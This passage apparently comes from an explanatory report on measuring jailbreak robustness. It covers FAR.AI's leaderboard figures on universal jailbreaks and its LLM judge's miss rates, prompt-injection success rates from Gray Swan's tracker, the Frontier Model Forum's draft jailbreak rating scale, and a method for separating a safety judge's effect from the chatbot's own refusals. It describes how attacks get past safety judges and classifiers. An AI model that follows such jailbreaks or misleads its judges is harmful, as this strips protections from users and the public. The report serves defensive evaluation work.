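The large gap between the two pairs of models is convincing because both pairs faced the same attacks. The exact prices are less certain. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, since nobody found a universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

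None of the attacks adapted to the model's responses, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the result a floor and warns that finding no universal jailbreak in these tests doesn't certify a model as secure. The search method also made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

The leaderboard itself depends on an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which scores each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are high enough. On 600 answers labelled by people, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones (33% in biology). These figures were calculated after reviewers rechecked only the answers where the judge and the original label disagreed, so any mistakes the two shared would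 have gone unnoticed.

If these error rates applied equally to every attack, one that actually worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The errors probably aren't spread that evenly. With a miss rate of 33% in biology, even a perfect attack would appear to work on only about 67% of requests on average, yet FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The researchers also selected many of the labelled answers based on the grader's verdicts, which affects the measured miss rate. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher than the table shows, but these error rates aren't enough to calculate it.

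Other public measurements also cover complete AI systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares a system's safety score under attack with its score on ordinary requests and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a self-funded tracker with 17 benchmarks on December 1, 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

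### A draft rating for jailbreaks

Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers also dispute the severity of jailbreaks that researchers report, and decide for themselves when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports such problems to developers.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its members. Anthropic had published its own early draft of a similar scale in July. The Forum's version gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains:

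| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

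The first two scores describe severity, and the last two describe likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low that rating can be. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

The ratings may help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but they don't measure how badly a judge failed. A jailbreak could fool a judge every time and still score 0 for capability gain if other tools already offer the same help. The same jailbreak could also get a lower rating later as those tools improve, even if the judge hadn't changed.

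### Isolating the judge's contribution

Neither the leaderboard nor the draft framework separates the judge's effect from that of the rest of the system. An attack can fail because the chatbot refuses, a guard blocks the request, or a probe stops the answer. Anthropic's red-teaming counts have a similar problem because the guarded models changed along with the classifiers.

Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to 2 of 100 attacks. In the first, the chatbot would answer 40 of them, but the judge blocks 38. In the second, the chatbot answers only 2, and the judge blocks neither. Both systems get the same score, but the first depends almost entirely on its judge. If an attacker learns to mislead both judges completely, the first system will give 40 harmful answers and the second will still give 2.

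Developers can distinguish these cases by running the same attacks with the judge on and off and recording its verdict on each exchange. They can also put different judges around the same chatbot, or give one judge a fixed collection of harmful answers with and without misdirection. The fixed collection measures the judge alone but doesn't let attackers adapt, so developers also need a live comparison that gives attackers equal time and attempts in each condition. Outside testers usually need the developer's help to do this, because they can't switch off a commercial model's safeguards or see each component's verdict themselves.
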